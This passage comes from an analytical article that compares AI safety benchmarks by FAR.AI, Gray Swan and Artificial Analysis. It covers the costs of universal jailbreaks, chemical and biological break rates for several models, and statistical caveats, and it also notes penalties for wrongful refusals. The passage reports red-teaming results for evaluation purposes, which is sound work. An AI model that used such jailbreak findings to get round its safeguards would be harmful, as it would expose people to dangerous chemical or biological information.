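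If finding a universal jailbreak costs $14,200 on average and every candidate has the same chance of success, an attacker has almost a 10% chance of finding one for $1,420 or less. The technical report's claim that an attacker "will have to spend" at least the full amount is therefore too strong.

The bound is also identical for every model and domain without a universal jailbreak, including Grok and Gemini in biology. If the attacker skips the eight-request check, the estimate for Grok in the chemical domain rises from $102 to $719, but the bound stays at $14,200. The bound depends mostly on how long FAR.AI searched.

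FAR.AI says the models differ in cost by more than a hundredfold. Comparing $58 with $14,200 gives a factor of about 240, but the $58 is an average over many jailbreaks and the $14,200 is an estimate for a single one. Using the single-jailbreak estimate for both gives a factor of 70 to 140 for Grok, depending on the domain. The true factor could be larger because $14,200 is a lower bound.

The $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that is universal in at least one domain, but the announcement also says it was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Grok in biology. The $58 attack may still have produced some harmful biological responses, but that figure doesn't measure this.

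These costs are all for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, and none includes the cost of a suspended account. On a hosted service, thousands of failed attempts may attract attention. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

### Reading the rankings together

Gray Swan's newest results include none of FAR.AI's four main models, but they cover later models from OpenAI and Google. In both rankings, OpenAI's chemical safeguards held up better than Google's. FAR.AI found universal chemical jailbreaks for Gemini 3.1 Pro but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Gray Swan reports a higher chemical break rate for Gemini 4 Neon than for either GPT-6.2 model. This is weak evidence of a lasting difference between the companies, because the models, attacks and dates all differ.

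In biology, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie at zero under FAR.AI's random search, while Gray Swan's break rate for Gemini 4 Neon is about twice that for GPT-6.2 Astra. A one-attempt rate can distinguish models that both fall below FAR.AI's 75% threshold. The sample-size formula from the previous section suggests about 620 independent trials per model would be enough to detect the gap between Astra and Neon. Detecting the gap between Astra (2.9%) and GPT-6.2 Sol (3.3%) would take about 29,000 per model, so a reader should treat those two as tied unless Gray Swan ran a very large test.

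FAR.AI's ranking is the best of the three for a regulator who wants to know which services fail against well-known attacks. It clearly shows that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed against them in July in every domain but biology. Gray Swan's tracker is more useful for following new releases, since it covers many more models and adds results within days. A business choosing a general-purpose model should start with the Artificial Analysis index because it penalizes wrongful refusals. The business should also look at the two rates behind the score and check whether it would be running what Artificial Analysis tested.

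| Question | Artificial Analysis | FAR.AI | Gray Swan (chemical and biological tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose definition of harm? | Near universally condemned harms, chosen with industry partners | FAR.AI's 360 goals, half of them rated by outside experts | Gray Swan's own private test items |
| Which harmless requests? | Requests about the same types of harm | None | None in the break rates |
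| What budget? | Common adversarial techniques | 1,000 random and 500 expert-designed fixed attacks per model | One attempt, with single-turn and multi-turn attacks |
| What does the judge decide? | Whether the model refused or complied | Whether the response is compliant, relevant and harmful enough, using GPT-5.4-mini | Whether the attack broke the model |
| What is uncertain? | The order of some models, which can depend on the weight on refusals | Resistance to adaptive attacks, and the order of the two models with no universal jailbreaks | Small gaps between low rates, and the order after many attempts |
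| Bare model or hosted service? | Hosted services for proprietary models, bare models for open weights | Hosted services | Probably hosted services for closed models |
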